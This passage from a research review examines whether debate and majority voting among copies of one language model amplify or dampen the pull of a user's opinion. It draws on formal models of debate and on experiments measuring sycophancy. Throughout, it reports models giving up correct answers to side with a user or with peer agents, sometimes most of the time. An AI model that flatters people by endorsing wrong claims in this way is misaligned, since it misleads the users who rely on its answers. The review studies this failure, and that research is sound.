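She also couldn't rely on the size of the majority to warn her that an answer was wrong. On roughly the fifth of questions where Bahuguna's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only about half the time for Qwen and less than a third of the time for Llama. Letting models reason at length may make agreement even less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. None of these sampling experiments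 included a user's opinion.

### Debate that adds up answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested what debate adds beyond voting. Its main experiments used five copies of one model and did not include a user's opinion. Averaged over seven tests, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1%, the best form of debate scored 73.8%, and a simple vote without debate scored 76.9%. The ranking was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

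Choi and colleagues explain this by treating each copy's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The weights behave like coloured balls in an urn. Suppose every copy starts with two balls for "replace" and three for "repair".

1. Each copy draws a ball at random and gives that answer, so it says "replace" 40% of the time.
2. Each copy reads all five answers, including its own.
3. For every answer it has read, the copy adds a ball of that colour to its urn.
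4. It draws again from the fuller urn, and the process repeats.

If two of the five copies answer "replace", each urn then holds four "replace" balls out of ten, which is still 40%. If four copies answer "replace", the share rises to 60%, and if none do, it falls to 20%. The average across all possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 40%.

In general, suppose each copy holds S balls, a share p of them labeled "replace", and reads n answers. Each answer is "replace" with probability p, so the copy adds np such balls on average. Its expected new share is (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. This makes the share a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Individual debates still drift, possibly far, but the drifts in the two directions cancel out on average.

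The result requires that each copy's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when copies read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where only the first initially gives the right answer. After one exchange, their beliefs in that answer are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, so the middle agent's belief no longer matches the average of the three. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of answers that the copies can count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that open-ended writing doesn't fit this assumption, although Choi and colleagues suggest counting similar answers together. The mathematical model also omits the content of the answers, including the new arguments that persuasive-arguments theory relies on.

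The proof holds whether or not the answer is correct. If the user's remark raises each copy's starting belief in "replace" from 40% to 60%, the average belief after debate is still 40% without the remark and 60% with it. Debate therefore doesn't amplify the remark's 20-point effect on the average copy.

Debate can slightly reduce the amplification from voting. Without discussion, the vote in this example goes to "replace" 31.7% of the time when the user is silent and 68.3% when she favours it. After one round of debate, the figures are 33.3% and 66.7%. After reading the same answers, the copies lean the same way, so their votes are less independent and the group behaves a little more like a single copy.

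Choi and colleagues checked the theorem by measuring the average accuracy of the five copies over five rounds. In most cases it stayed roughly flat. Qwen's accuracy started and ended at 80.2% on medical questions and went from 79.0% to 78.7% on a sentence-completion test. But on formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is hard to call constant even with only 126 questions.

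The measurements also seem to begin after the copies have read one another's responses once. On arithmetic, Qwen's trajectory starts at 54%, whereas a single copy scored 81%. If that reading is right, the first exchange lowered accuracy a lot, and the flat line doesn't show that drop. On five of the seven tests, however, the starting point is within two points of the single copy's score.

Average accuracy could also stay flat while copies grow more accurate on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones. To test the theorem properly, an experimenter would have to repeat the same debate many times on each question. Choi and colleagues reran single rounds on formal logic five times from the same starting state, and accuracy changed by about two points or less, but they averaged this result over questions too.

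Results from more recent models support the theorem better on matters of opinion. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) built each group of agents from a single model, gave the agents starting opinions between 0 and 100, and let them exchange views. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food, groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash ended within about 1.5 points of their starting average.

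The average often moved on settled facts. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups shifted 27 to 46 points towards rejecting the claims that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat, whatever their starting opinions, while Gemini groups kept their starting average. A constant average may be a reasonable assumption for questions of taste, but some models will move the group's opinion back towards what they learned in training. This would reduce agreement with a user who is plainly wrong and increase agreement with one who is right.

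### Debate that multiplies evidence

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) reaches a different prediction because its agents combine answers differently. Each agent tries to infer the idea, or "concept", behind a question. For each candidate concept, it multiplies how plausible the concept was beforehand by how well it fits the question and by how well it fits each answer the agent has read. Each answer adds another factor to the product, so several similar answers quickly outweigh everything else.

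Suppose copies again start at 40% for "replace", or odds of 2 to 3, and that each "replace" answer they read doubles those odds while each "repair" answer halves them. After reading four "replace" answers and one "repair", a copy's odds are 16 to 3, or 84%, compared with 60% in the urn model. After the more typical result of two "replace" and three "repair", its belief in "replace" drops to 25%. Averaged over all possible first answers, belief in "replace" falls from 40% to 31.4% in one round. For copies that start at 60%, the average rises to 68.6%.

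The table compares these predictions for a remark that raises a single copy's rate from 40% to 60%. The factor of two is invented, so the last row illustrates how multiplying evidence works but does not estimate how large the effect is.

| Procedure | User silent | User favours "replace" | User effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Vote among five copies, no debate | 31.7% | 68.3% | 37 points |
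| Average copy after one round, adding up answers | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Vote after one round, adding up answers | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33 points |
| Average copy after one round, multiplying evidence | 31.4% | 68.6% | 37 points |

Estornell and Liu prove that when copies of one model debate, the chance that another round changes the idea they find most likely approaches zero as the number of copies grows. They also prove that enough similar answers outweigh the other answers and even the question itself. If the user's remark is part of the question, its direct influence should fade as the copies come to agree, but the majority it created in the first round would remain.

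They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. They model an agent with a misconception as one without it that has read an extra message supporting the wrong idea. A user's mistaken remark is such a message, and every copy reads it.

The proofs apply to very large groups and assume that agents treat each answer as separate evidence. Copies that took their shared training into account would give one another's answers less weight, which would weaken the effect. To test whether models follow the majority, Estornell and Liu showed GPT-3.5, Mistral and two Llama models eleven earlier answers, varying how many gave a randomly chosen target answer. The models repeated the target more often when more of the eleven answers gave it. The urn model also predicts this increase, so this result alone can't show whether models add or multiply. Accuracy usually improved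 in debates among six copies of one model, but Estornell and Liu did not compare debate with a simple vote, so counting votes may explain much of the gain.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the constant-belief theorem is compatible with proofs that debate helps. Debate is neutral when all agents hold the same beliefs and exchange them symmetrically, but can raise accuracy when at least one answer clearly points to the truth. The same mechanism could spread a mistake if a copy defended the user's wrong answer just as convincingly.

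### When a small lean tips the group

Both of these models make the group's response grow fairly smoothly with the copies' starting lean. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, predicts a threshold instead, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the group's average position, from −1 if every copy says "repair" to +1 if every copy says "replace". In a large group it changes from round to round according to

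m(next) = tanh[β(J × m + h)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. J is the strength of conformity, h is a small constant bias towards one answer, and β is larger when the copies answer less randomly. When βJ exceeds 1, even a tiny bias can tip the whole group.

Okawa uses h for biases from training, but a user's remark that stays in the prompt could have the same effect. Suppose the remark sets βh at 0.1, which moves a single copy from 50% to 55% in favour of "replace". If βJ is 0.5, a group that starts evenly split settles at about 60%. If βJ is 1.5, meaning strong conformity, it settles at about 95%. But at that same βJ, a group that starts with 90% for "repair" stays there despite the remark. Strong conformity would therefore amplify the user's influence when the copies are undecided and block it when most already disagree with her.

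In Okawa's experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose investments, and six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, with no user opinion to follow. At sampling temperatures below 0.5, where answers vary little, the copies' initial preference for American shares or for their own model's writing became a consensus within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, this happened less readily. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments at a temperature of 1.0, which may partly explain why their averages stayed mostly flat. Okawa's theory also predicts a more gradual change, without a sharp threshold, in groups as small as five or six copies.

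### A user whose remark returns every round

In Choi and colleagues' model, the question affects only the starting beliefs, and every later change comes from the copies' answers. But their actual prompt repeats the question in each round, and Kasprova and colleagues' program repeats the user's claim. A repeated remark could influence the copies each time they read it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that the constant-belief result fails when a steady push towards one answer is added, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that it also fails when confident agents are given more weight.

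In a simple hypothetical model, each copy adopts the user's answer with probability w in every round and otherwise adopts the last answer of a randomly chosen peer. If a share x of the copies agrees with the user now, the expected share in the next round is w + (1 − w)x.

| Expected share agreeing with the user | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
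| w = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A weight of only one in ten adds 21 points in four rounds, and in the long run every copy agrees with the user. In physics, this is a version of the "voter model", in which people copy randomly chosen neighbours. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, 2007) added "zealots", who never change their opinion. The user is a zealot whom every copy can hear. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (2012) reviews this work and notes that with zealots present, the others' starting opinions eventually make no difference.

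A single copy that rereads the remark for four rounds, each time adopting the user's answer with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeping its own, follows the same formula and also rises from 0.40 to 0.61. The re-asking control would therefore account for all 21 points, so none of the rise is amplification by the other copies.

The illustration assumes that the user's pull acts again in each round, and there is some evidence for this in single agents. *SPINE* (2026) put models under sustained pressure from a user and found that, for every model, the share of cases in which it had given way rose with the number of turns. But the user kept pressing the point, which is stronger pressure than a single remark left in a prompt. The measure is also cumulative, so it could not have fallen. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with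 the user accumulated as a model got more turns and more chances to reconsider. In some of its longer conversations, more capable models drifted further than weaker ones. Neither result gives a value for w in a group.

The assumption that copies forget their first answers is more doubtful. A debate prompt usually includes the copy's own previous answer, and the copy may keep returning to it. Yang uses a model in which agents remain anchored to their starting opinions. If an outside influence has weight η in each round and peers have weight γ, the group's average moves a fraction η/(1 − γ) of the way towards that influence and then stops. With η at 0.1, a single copy that starts at 40% would end at 46% however often it reread the remark. A group would end higher, which would be real amplification, because each copy would also respond to peers that the remark had already moved.

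Yang measured how far current models move towards their neighbours' opinions, which gives rough values for γ. When five neighbours gave only numbers, γ was 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.67 for GPT-5.5. With these values, the formula gives final group agreement of 50% and 58%, which is 4 and 12 points above the re-asked single copy. When the neighbours wrote free text, γ was only about 0.2 for both models, which adds less than two points. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, it was close to zero. These calculations apply values measured on an opinion scale to a probability of agreeing, and Yang did not measure a user's pull, so they show only that peers might add between zero and about 12 points.

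Other findings suggest that the user's view would compete with the model's own preference. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), the equations could describe how the agents' opinions changed only when they included a bias independent of the agents' starting opinions. If each copy in the illustration also returns to the model's own preference, "repair", with probability 0.1 in every round, agreement with the user reaches only 46% after four rounds and levels off at 50%.

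Real influence may not add up this simply either. In Yang's tests, the models that moved furthest towards a single neighbour tended to move less towards a group that wrote free text, although with 15 models this could be chance. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that groups from some model families ended outside the range of their members' initial opinions, which pure averaging cannot produce. A fixed w is therefore unlikely to describe every round. An experimenter could directly measure the effect of rereading by deleting the remark from every round after the first and changing nothing else. In the simple illustration, agreement would then stay at 40% instead of rising to 61%.

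## Experiments in which the group sees the user's opinion

No published experiment seems to have told debating copies of one model what a user thinks and then compared their answer with a single copy's. In the nearest study of discussion, Kasprova and colleagues gave the user's opinion to six different models. In another study, copies of one model debated after reading a false passage, with no user involved. Researchers have also tested how copies of one model respond to a user's suggestion, but those copies only voted or criticised their own answers. None of these experiments measures amplification directly, but each narrows down what debate among copies might do.

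### Six models and a user who is always wrong

Kasprova and colleagues built their group from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. For each of 250 test questions from MMLU, they picked a wrong option at random. The user claimed that this option was right and asked whether the claim was correct. Each model replied only "correct" or "incorrect". In the next round, it read the question and the claim again, followed by the other five models' replies, and answered again. The group's answer was the majority reply after five rounds.

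The researchers measure sycophancy in three ways. The agreement rate is the share of all questions on which a model endorses the user's wrong answer. Stance-change sycophancy excludes questions on which the model had chosen that wrong answer when asked neutrally. Confident sycophancy excludes the same questions, but averages the probability the model gives to "correct" instead of counting its replies.

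Suppose a model picks the user's wrong option by itself on 10 of 100 questions. With the user present, it endorses that option on all 10 and on 18 of the other 90. Its agreement rate is 28%, but its stance-change sycophancy is only 20% (18 of 90). None of these measures requires knowing the right answer, so they would also work for the boiler question.

Accuracy in this experiment is the rate at which the model rejects the user's claim, because the user is always wrong and there are only two possible replies. A rise in accuracy is therefore the same result as a fall in agreement with the user, and a model that always said "incorrect" without reading the question would score 100%.

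Accuracy fell over the rounds when the models weren't told how sycophantic their peers were. Kasprova and colleagues then scored the six models for sycophancy on a separate set of 250 questions, sorted them under four labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and showed each model its peers' labels along with their replies. They calculated some scores by testing each model alone and others from practice discussions, using either the models' final answers or a running total that rose by 0.2 whenever a model switched to the user's side.

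The labels based on testing each model alone worked best. They raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. Llama 3B gained the most of any single model, at 22 points. On questions from 15 other subjects, the same scores raised majority accuracy by 14 points.

Part of this 10.5-point gain probably came from the explanation attached to the labels. It describes a sycophantic peer as one that tended to "validate the user's incorrect stance", which implies that the user is wrong. Labels assigned at random also generally reduced agreement with the user, though by less than the real ones. Labels based on the peers' accuracy also did worse than the sycophancy labels, and they made some models less accurate in some subjects. The models therefore seem to have used the information in the labels as well. Kasprova and colleagues plot these comparisons without stating the values, so it is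 hard to tell how much of the gain came from the explanation.

### Why accuracy fell during the discussion

In a conference poster, Kasprova and colleagues report that the models agreed with the user more in late rounds than in early ones, and conclude that multi-agent discussion "amplifies sycophancy". They did not include a re-asking control, so the fall in accuracy could in principle come from reading the user's claim five times.

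The design makes that explanation unlikely for most of the discussion. A model's prompt never includes its own previous reply, so a model without peers would get the same prompt in every later round. Its answers might vary at random, but nothing would make them drift. After the first exchange, only the peers' replies change between prompts, so any further fall in accuracy must have come through those replies.

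The first exchange is harder to interpret because it also adds several lines of instructions to the prompt, including a reminder that the model can change its answer. Extra text alone can have a large effect, as the abstaining peers did in Hu and Qu's safety panels.

The drop in accuracy is also a little surprising, because most of the models rejected most of the user's claims when they answered alone. Qwen 14B, the most sycophantic, endorsed about half of them in its worst subjects, and Qwen 32B endorsed almost none. A group that followed its majority should usually have moved away from the user. Either the models switched to "correct" more readily than to "incorrect", or the ones that sided with the user had more influence.

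There is some evidence that some models influenced their peers more than others did. Whenever a model switched positions, Kasprova and colleagues credited the peers that had held its new position in the previous round. Llama 3B received 23 to 27% of the credit for each other model's switches, compared with 20% if the five peers had shared it equally. But this measure cannot separate influence from coincidence, because Llama 3B would also get credit if it agreed with the user early and Qwen 7B later did the same independently.

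A greater readiness to switch to "correct" could come from the user's claim or from a general tendency to say yes. Models can respond unevenly to peers even with no user present. When peers disagreed with them, Hu and Qu's models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17%. To separate the two explanations, Kasprova and colleagues would have needed to run the same discussion with nobody endorsing the option, and again with a user who was right. Their results are good evidence that peers' replies spread agreement with wrong claims through this group, but they do not establish that discussion increased the effect of the user's opinion.

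Copies of a single model might behave quite differently from this mixed group. Five copies of Qwen 32B would rarely include one that sided with the user, so there would be little agreement with the user to spread. Copies of Qwen 14B answering questions on machine learning would start about evenly split on average, so a small influence could decide the outcome.

Two details of the prompt probably affected the result in opposite directions. The model could not see its own last reply and compare it with its peers' replies, which should exaggerate their influence. But the peers' replies appeared inside the user's message, which may have weakened their influence. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) found that peers quoted in the user's message had to be unanimous to overturn a model's correct answer, while a majority was enough when their answers appeared as tool output or in a message marked as the assistant's.

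One-word replies contain no arguments, so this experiment can hardly test persuasive-arguments theory. At most, a model might have inferred reasons for its peers' replies, but it could not write them down. The experiment also cannot separate conformity from social comparison, because with only two possible answers a model cannot take a more extreme position than its peers.

The labels are more informative about Friedkin's account, in which the outcome depends on how much weight each member gives the others. They gave the models a reason to trust some peers less without adding any arguments about the question, and the group's answers changed. However, influence changed unevenly. With labels from the single-model tests, Llama 3B's share of the credit for Llama 8B's switches fell from 24% to 15%, while its share for Qwen 14B's switches stayed at 27%.

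### Copies that have all read the same false passage

In the boiler example, all five copies read the same remark before answering. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation with a passage that supported a wrong answer. They gave the passage to none, one, two or all three copies of a model, then had the copies debate for up to five turns. They ran this with Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions of common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgement. For comparison, they took a majority vote among three copies that had read the same material but did not debate.

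When all three copies had read the passage, debate usually produced more correct answers than the vote. The gain reached 24 points when the debaters voted at the end, and 29 points when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. With Llama-3.3, however, debate did 7 points worse than the vote on common-sense questions. When no copy had read the passage, debate and voting did about equally well, so debate helped mainly by correcting some of the errors the passage caused.

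These results allow a rough version of the four-cell comparison, with the false passage in place of the user's opinion. On moral questions, the passages used in the debates lowered a single copy's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, depending on the model. When all three debaters had read the passage, the group's accuracy fell by at most 47 points for any model on any type of question. Debate therefore reduced the passage's effect on moral questions by at least 10 points instead of amplifying it. This estimate is approximate because the single copies and the debaters had different prompts. The debating groups still ended 16 to 45 points below a single copy that had not read the passage.

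Debate might not affect the influence of a user's opinion in the same way as that of a false passage. A copy can check the passage's claims against what it already knows, and its objection can help the other copies. But a remark such as "I'm leaning towards a new boiler" contains nothing to refute. The debaters in this experiment also exchanged reasoning, while Kasprova and colleagues' models exchanged single words. This might explain why discussion weakened a shared error in one experiment and strengthened it in the other, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

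Debate did worse than voting when only one copy had read the passage. The other two copies could outvote it, but in a debate it sometimes persuaded them. On moral questions, all three models were 7 to 12 points less accurate with debate than with voting. Similarly, if only one copy talks to the woman with the boiler and passes on her preference, a debate could spread that preference to the other copies, which would often have outvoted it.

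Speaking order also mattered. When the misled copy spoke last in each turn, a copy that disagreed with it adopted its answer 24 to 62% of the time. When it spoke first, the rate was at most 17%. Becker and colleagues also found that the misled copy had more effect because it disagreed with its peers more often, though it was no more persuasive than any other dissenter.

### Voting and self-criticism against a user's suggestion

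*MONICA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method meant to reduce sycophancy by adjusting a model's internal activity while it reasons. It compares this method with a majority vote among five answers from copies of one model, and with self-reflection by a single copy. Three small reasoning models answered exam questions accompanied by a user's remark such as "I think the answer must be C", where C was wrong.

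The table gives averages over the three models when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Test | Method | Correct | Matches the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Vote | 42.6% | 37.9% |
| | Self-reflection | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Vote | 31.6% | 41.6% |
| | Self-reflection | 30.4% | 39.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Vote | 33.3% | 4.6% |
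| | Self-reflection | 36.8% | 12.6% |

The group still often agreed with the user after voting. On MMLU, the majority of five gave the user's wrong answer to 38% of all questions and to 29% of those that a model had answered correctly without the suggestion.

Self-reflection matched the user slightly less often than the vote did on MMLU, but it was also right less often. About 28% of its answers were neither correct nor the user's, compared with 19% for the vote. Self-reflection would look better if judged only by agreement with the user, although the revised answers were mostly wrong in a different way. The three models varied by around ten points in how often they followed the user, so a four-point difference between the methods is weak evidence that either resists users better.

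For one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Hu and colleagues also report accuracy on MMLU for a single answer, without voting or self-reflection. With the user's suggestion in the prompt, a single answer was correct 38.1% of the time, a vote 42.0% and self-reflection 34.6%. The experiment also tested three other kinds of misleading hint, such as a wrong answer in leaked metadata. Voting was more accurate than a single answer for two of the four kinds of hint and less accurate for the other two, including leaked metadata, where it was 6 points lower. Self-reflection was less accurate than a single answer for all four.

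Voting gained slightly against the user's suggestion, which fits the voting formula if this model's most frequent answer was usually right on the questions where the user's remark had made its answers vary. But these figures count correct answers, not answers that match the user's, so they don't show how much voting amplifies agreement with the user. They give more reason to doubt that having a single copy criticize its own draft protects against the user's influence.

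### A single model that gets another turn

Each copy in a debate answers several times, so it matters whether extra turns alone make a model more agreeable. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After the first verdict, the user either asked "Are you sure?" or claimed the opposite. In another condition, the user gave no opinion and asked the model to list three reasons for and three against its verdict before deciding again.

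On average, the models reversed 8% of their verdicts after the neutral question and 25% after the contradiction. The neutral question controls for the effect of asking again, although "Are you sure?" already suggests some doubt. The user's opinion therefore added roughly 18 points. Listing reasons lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points even though there was no opinion to follow, so when models lose accuracy during reflection, the cause need not be sycophancy.

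The paper's main claim, that extra turns amplify sycophancy, has weaker support. It depends on a rise in the share of reviews that the models called truthful, which doesn't measure agreement with the user. When a model had said "truthful", the user contradicted it by saying "deceptive", so a model that switched to the user's answer would have lowered that share.

The published numbers also conflict. GPT-4.1 first called 92.5% of the reviews truthful and 7.5% deceptive, and the paper reports that it reversed 15.5% of its verdicts when contradicted. Even if it reversed every "deceptive" verdict, at least 8% of its verdicts must have changed from truthful to deceptive. That would leave at most 92% truthful, but the paper reports 96.5%. The reversal rates may be correct, but they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

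The study also compared separate conversations of two or three turns instead of following one conversation as it grew longer. It therefore cannot show whether agreement builds up from turn to turn, as the illustration with a repeated remark assumed.

### How readily current models side with a user

A vote among copies increases or reduces the user's influence, depending on how often a single copy sides with her. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens for 13 assistants that were current in May 2026. The tests used 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, most of them disputed, on subjects such as abortion, free will and pension reform. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who favoured the claim, opposed it or was undecided, and talked to the assistant for five turns.

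Nogueira and colleagues call an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it ends up endorsing the claim with the user who favours it and rejecting it with the user who opposes it. The measure is strict, since an assistant that only moves from rejecting a claim to a neutral position does not count. In one version of the test, the user kept pressing the assistant for its opinion, and in the other, the user argued for one side and never asked for it.

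| Assistant | Sycophantic when pressed for its opinion | Sycophantic when the user only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 89% |
| Median of all 13 | 50% | 79% |

When the user argued for a position, the typical assistant agreed with the user on about four topics in five, whichever side the user took. Some assistants even gave way on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where they had mostly held firm when asked for their opinion. Good arguments give an assistant some reason to change its view, but these assistants could be persuaded of either side, depending on which one the user argued. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 kept their positions much better, so this behaviour is not inevitable in a capable model.

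According to the voting formula, a vote among five copies should increase the user's influence on more topics for Mistral Large 3 than for Haiku 4.5. Nogueira and colleagues ran only one conversation for each combination of topic, user and test version, so their results cannot show on which topics a single copy's answer varies enough between conversations for a vote to make much difference.

How the user phrases an opinion also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and compared a flat statement of a wrong answer with appeals to authority, to other people's views, and to the user's own belief or conviction. The flat statement affected the models' reasoning most, making it sycophantic in 79% of cases for GPT-5.4 Mini and 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. Expressions of conviction generally had the least effect. A user who writes "the answer is B" may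 therefore influence the copies more than one who writes "I'm sure it's B", which supports the suspicion that part of the effect comes from seeing an answer in the prompt.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models with patients who believed in a wrong diagnosis but offered no new symptoms. Larger models and models with extra medical training changed their leading diagnosis less often, but they still changed it in some cases.

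A model's average rate of giving in to the user leaves out most of the variation that affects a vote among its copies. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) separated differences between models from differences among 500 medical questions. In conversations of several turns, the odds of a sycophantic answer were about 16 times as high on a high-sycophancy question as on an average one, and 5.6 times as high for a high-sycophancy model as for an average one. In single-turn tests, the factors were 67 and 3.2. If a single copy gives in 20% of the time on an average question, it would give in 80% of the time on a question with 16 times the odds. A majority vote among five copies would lower the 20% to 6% but raise the 80% to 94%.

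The user's apparent expertise could also move a question across the threshold. In the same study, the odds that a model gave in over several turns were 2.6 times higher when the user claimed to be a physician than when the user was a layperson. At that ratio, a copy that gave in to a layperson 30% of the time would give in to a user who claimed to be a physician 53% of the time. If five such copies voted, the group would give in 16% of the time to the layperson and 55% of the time to the claimed physician, a difference of 39 points instead of 23.

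## Experiments comparing the pull of a user with the pull of other agents

Suppose that the woman's remark brings two of the five copies round to "replace" before any copy has read another's answer. What happens next depends on how strongly the copies influence one another. If a copy follows its peers more readily than it follows a user, debate could amplify her view in two steps:

1. Her remark alone moves some of the copies.
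2. The remaining copies read those answers and follow them, although the remark itself had not moved them.

The same influence could work against her. If her remark changes only one copy's recommendation, that copy then reads four recommendations to repair the boiler and may change back. So if peer influence is strong, the outcome would depend on how many copies she wins over at the start, much as in Okawa's model of magnets.

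Plenty of evidence shows that a user's remark alone can change a model's answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and the lowest rate for any model was 46.6%. These figures include questions on which a model would have picked the user's option anyway. Nogueira and colleagues found that many current assistants also agree with users often, though some do so far less than others. It is less clear that other agents influence a model more than users do.

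### Three agreeing models against an insistent user

In *Not Just RLHF*, Adarsh Kumarappan and Ananya Mujoo (2026) tested both kinds of pressure on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used 400 MMLU questions on history, government and philosophy that the model answered correctly by itself with more than 80% probability. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and had either a user or three other models endorse it.

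The user called the right answer "definitively, without doubt, unmistakenly, wrong" but gave no reasons. The three peers, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, had each written two or three persuasive sentences for the wrong answer. The prompt quoted these under the models' names and ended with the statement that all three agreed. Llama read the messages once and answered once, so there was no debate, and it never saw the user's and the peers' messages together.

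| What Llama read | Gave up the right answer |
|---|---|
| A user insisting on the wrong answer | 44.0% |
| The same user, repeating the claim to match the length of the peers' text | 45.5% |
| Three named peers with persuasive arguments | 75.8% |
| Three named peers with weak arguments | 30.3% |
| Three unnamed persuasive arguments, with no claim of agreement | 35.8% |
| The same unnamed arguments, with a claim that all three agree | 81.0% |
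| The named peers' text, placed as Llama's own earlier output | 97.8% |
| The named peers' text, placed as the output of a tool | 98.0% |

The peers moved Llama much more often than the user did, and the length of their messages does not explain the difference. But only the peers gave arguments. When those arguments were deliberately weak, the same three peers moved Llama less often than the user did.

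This matters for a debate because the copies would supply the reasons that the woman left out. She mentions only that she leans towards a new boiler, but a copy that sides with her would argue for one by citing gas bills and spare parts, and the other copies may find those arguments more persuasive than her remark.

Adding the closing sentence also raised how often the unnamed arguments moved Llama, from 36% to 81%. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the peers' pull comes mainly from the assertion of consensus, but the version without the sentence also left out the line in which each peer named its answer. Llama gave way 70% of the time when the same arguments ended with "The correct answer is B", which claims no agreement, and 82% of the time when they ended with a claim that three out of three sources said B. So stating the answer plainly accounts for about 34 points of the 46-point rise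 from 36% to 82%, and the claim of agreement for only about 12.

The sentence "The correct answer is B" swayed Llama 64% of the time even with no peers in the prompt. A user who calmly wrote that sentence might therefore have swayed Llama more often than the insistent user did, as the results of *Talked Out of the Truth* would suggest, and nearly as often as the three peers did. Much of the apparent difference in influence between user and peers may reflect how clearly each names an answer.

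Llama yielded to its peers almost every time when their text appeared where its own earlier output would go. Each message still carried another model's name, so the effect came from the text's position in the conversation. In a debate, that position normally holds the copy's own previous answer, so a copy that sided with the user in the first round may be unlikely to change its answer, whatever its peers write.

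### How large the gap really is

The 32-point gap between user and peers partly depends on how Kumarappan and Mujoo measured it. They forced Llama to name an option next and, rather than count written answers, checked whether its internal state at layer 25 of 32 looked more like the states that normally precede the right answer or the wrong one. But on these questions the user's influence first became visible at about layer 27, so a measurement at layer 25 could miss some of it. At the final layer, a separate classifier still found the right answer in 35.5% of cases after the user's claim and in 18.8% after the peers' arguments, a gap of about 17 points.

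The subject of the question also matters. The user moved Llama 65.5% of the time on 200 questions that required calculation. Peers moved it 74.5% of the time on 200 science and mathematics questions, almost the same rate as on history and philosophy. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that Llama can check a user's claim against a stored fact more easily than against a calculation it would have to redo.

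Other models responded quite differently to the same messages.

| Model | User insists | Three named peers | Peers' text as the model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5% | 87.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.4% | 15.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% | 8.3% | 43.2% |

Peers influenced Llama and Mistral more than the user did, but the user influenced Gemma much more than peers did, and neither had much effect on Qwen. For Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, one of the three arguments came from a copy of the model itself, but this evidently didn't make Gemma or Qwen follow the group. The two-step argument therefore cannot hold for language models in general. With copies of Gemma, the woman's remark would probably move about half the group on factual questions, and the others' answers would have little further effect.

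### The same answer from different speakers

To test whether it matters who the peers are, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, kept the peers' messages the same and changed only the label saying who wrote them. They tested 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw scripted answers from seven supposed earlier participants, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own.

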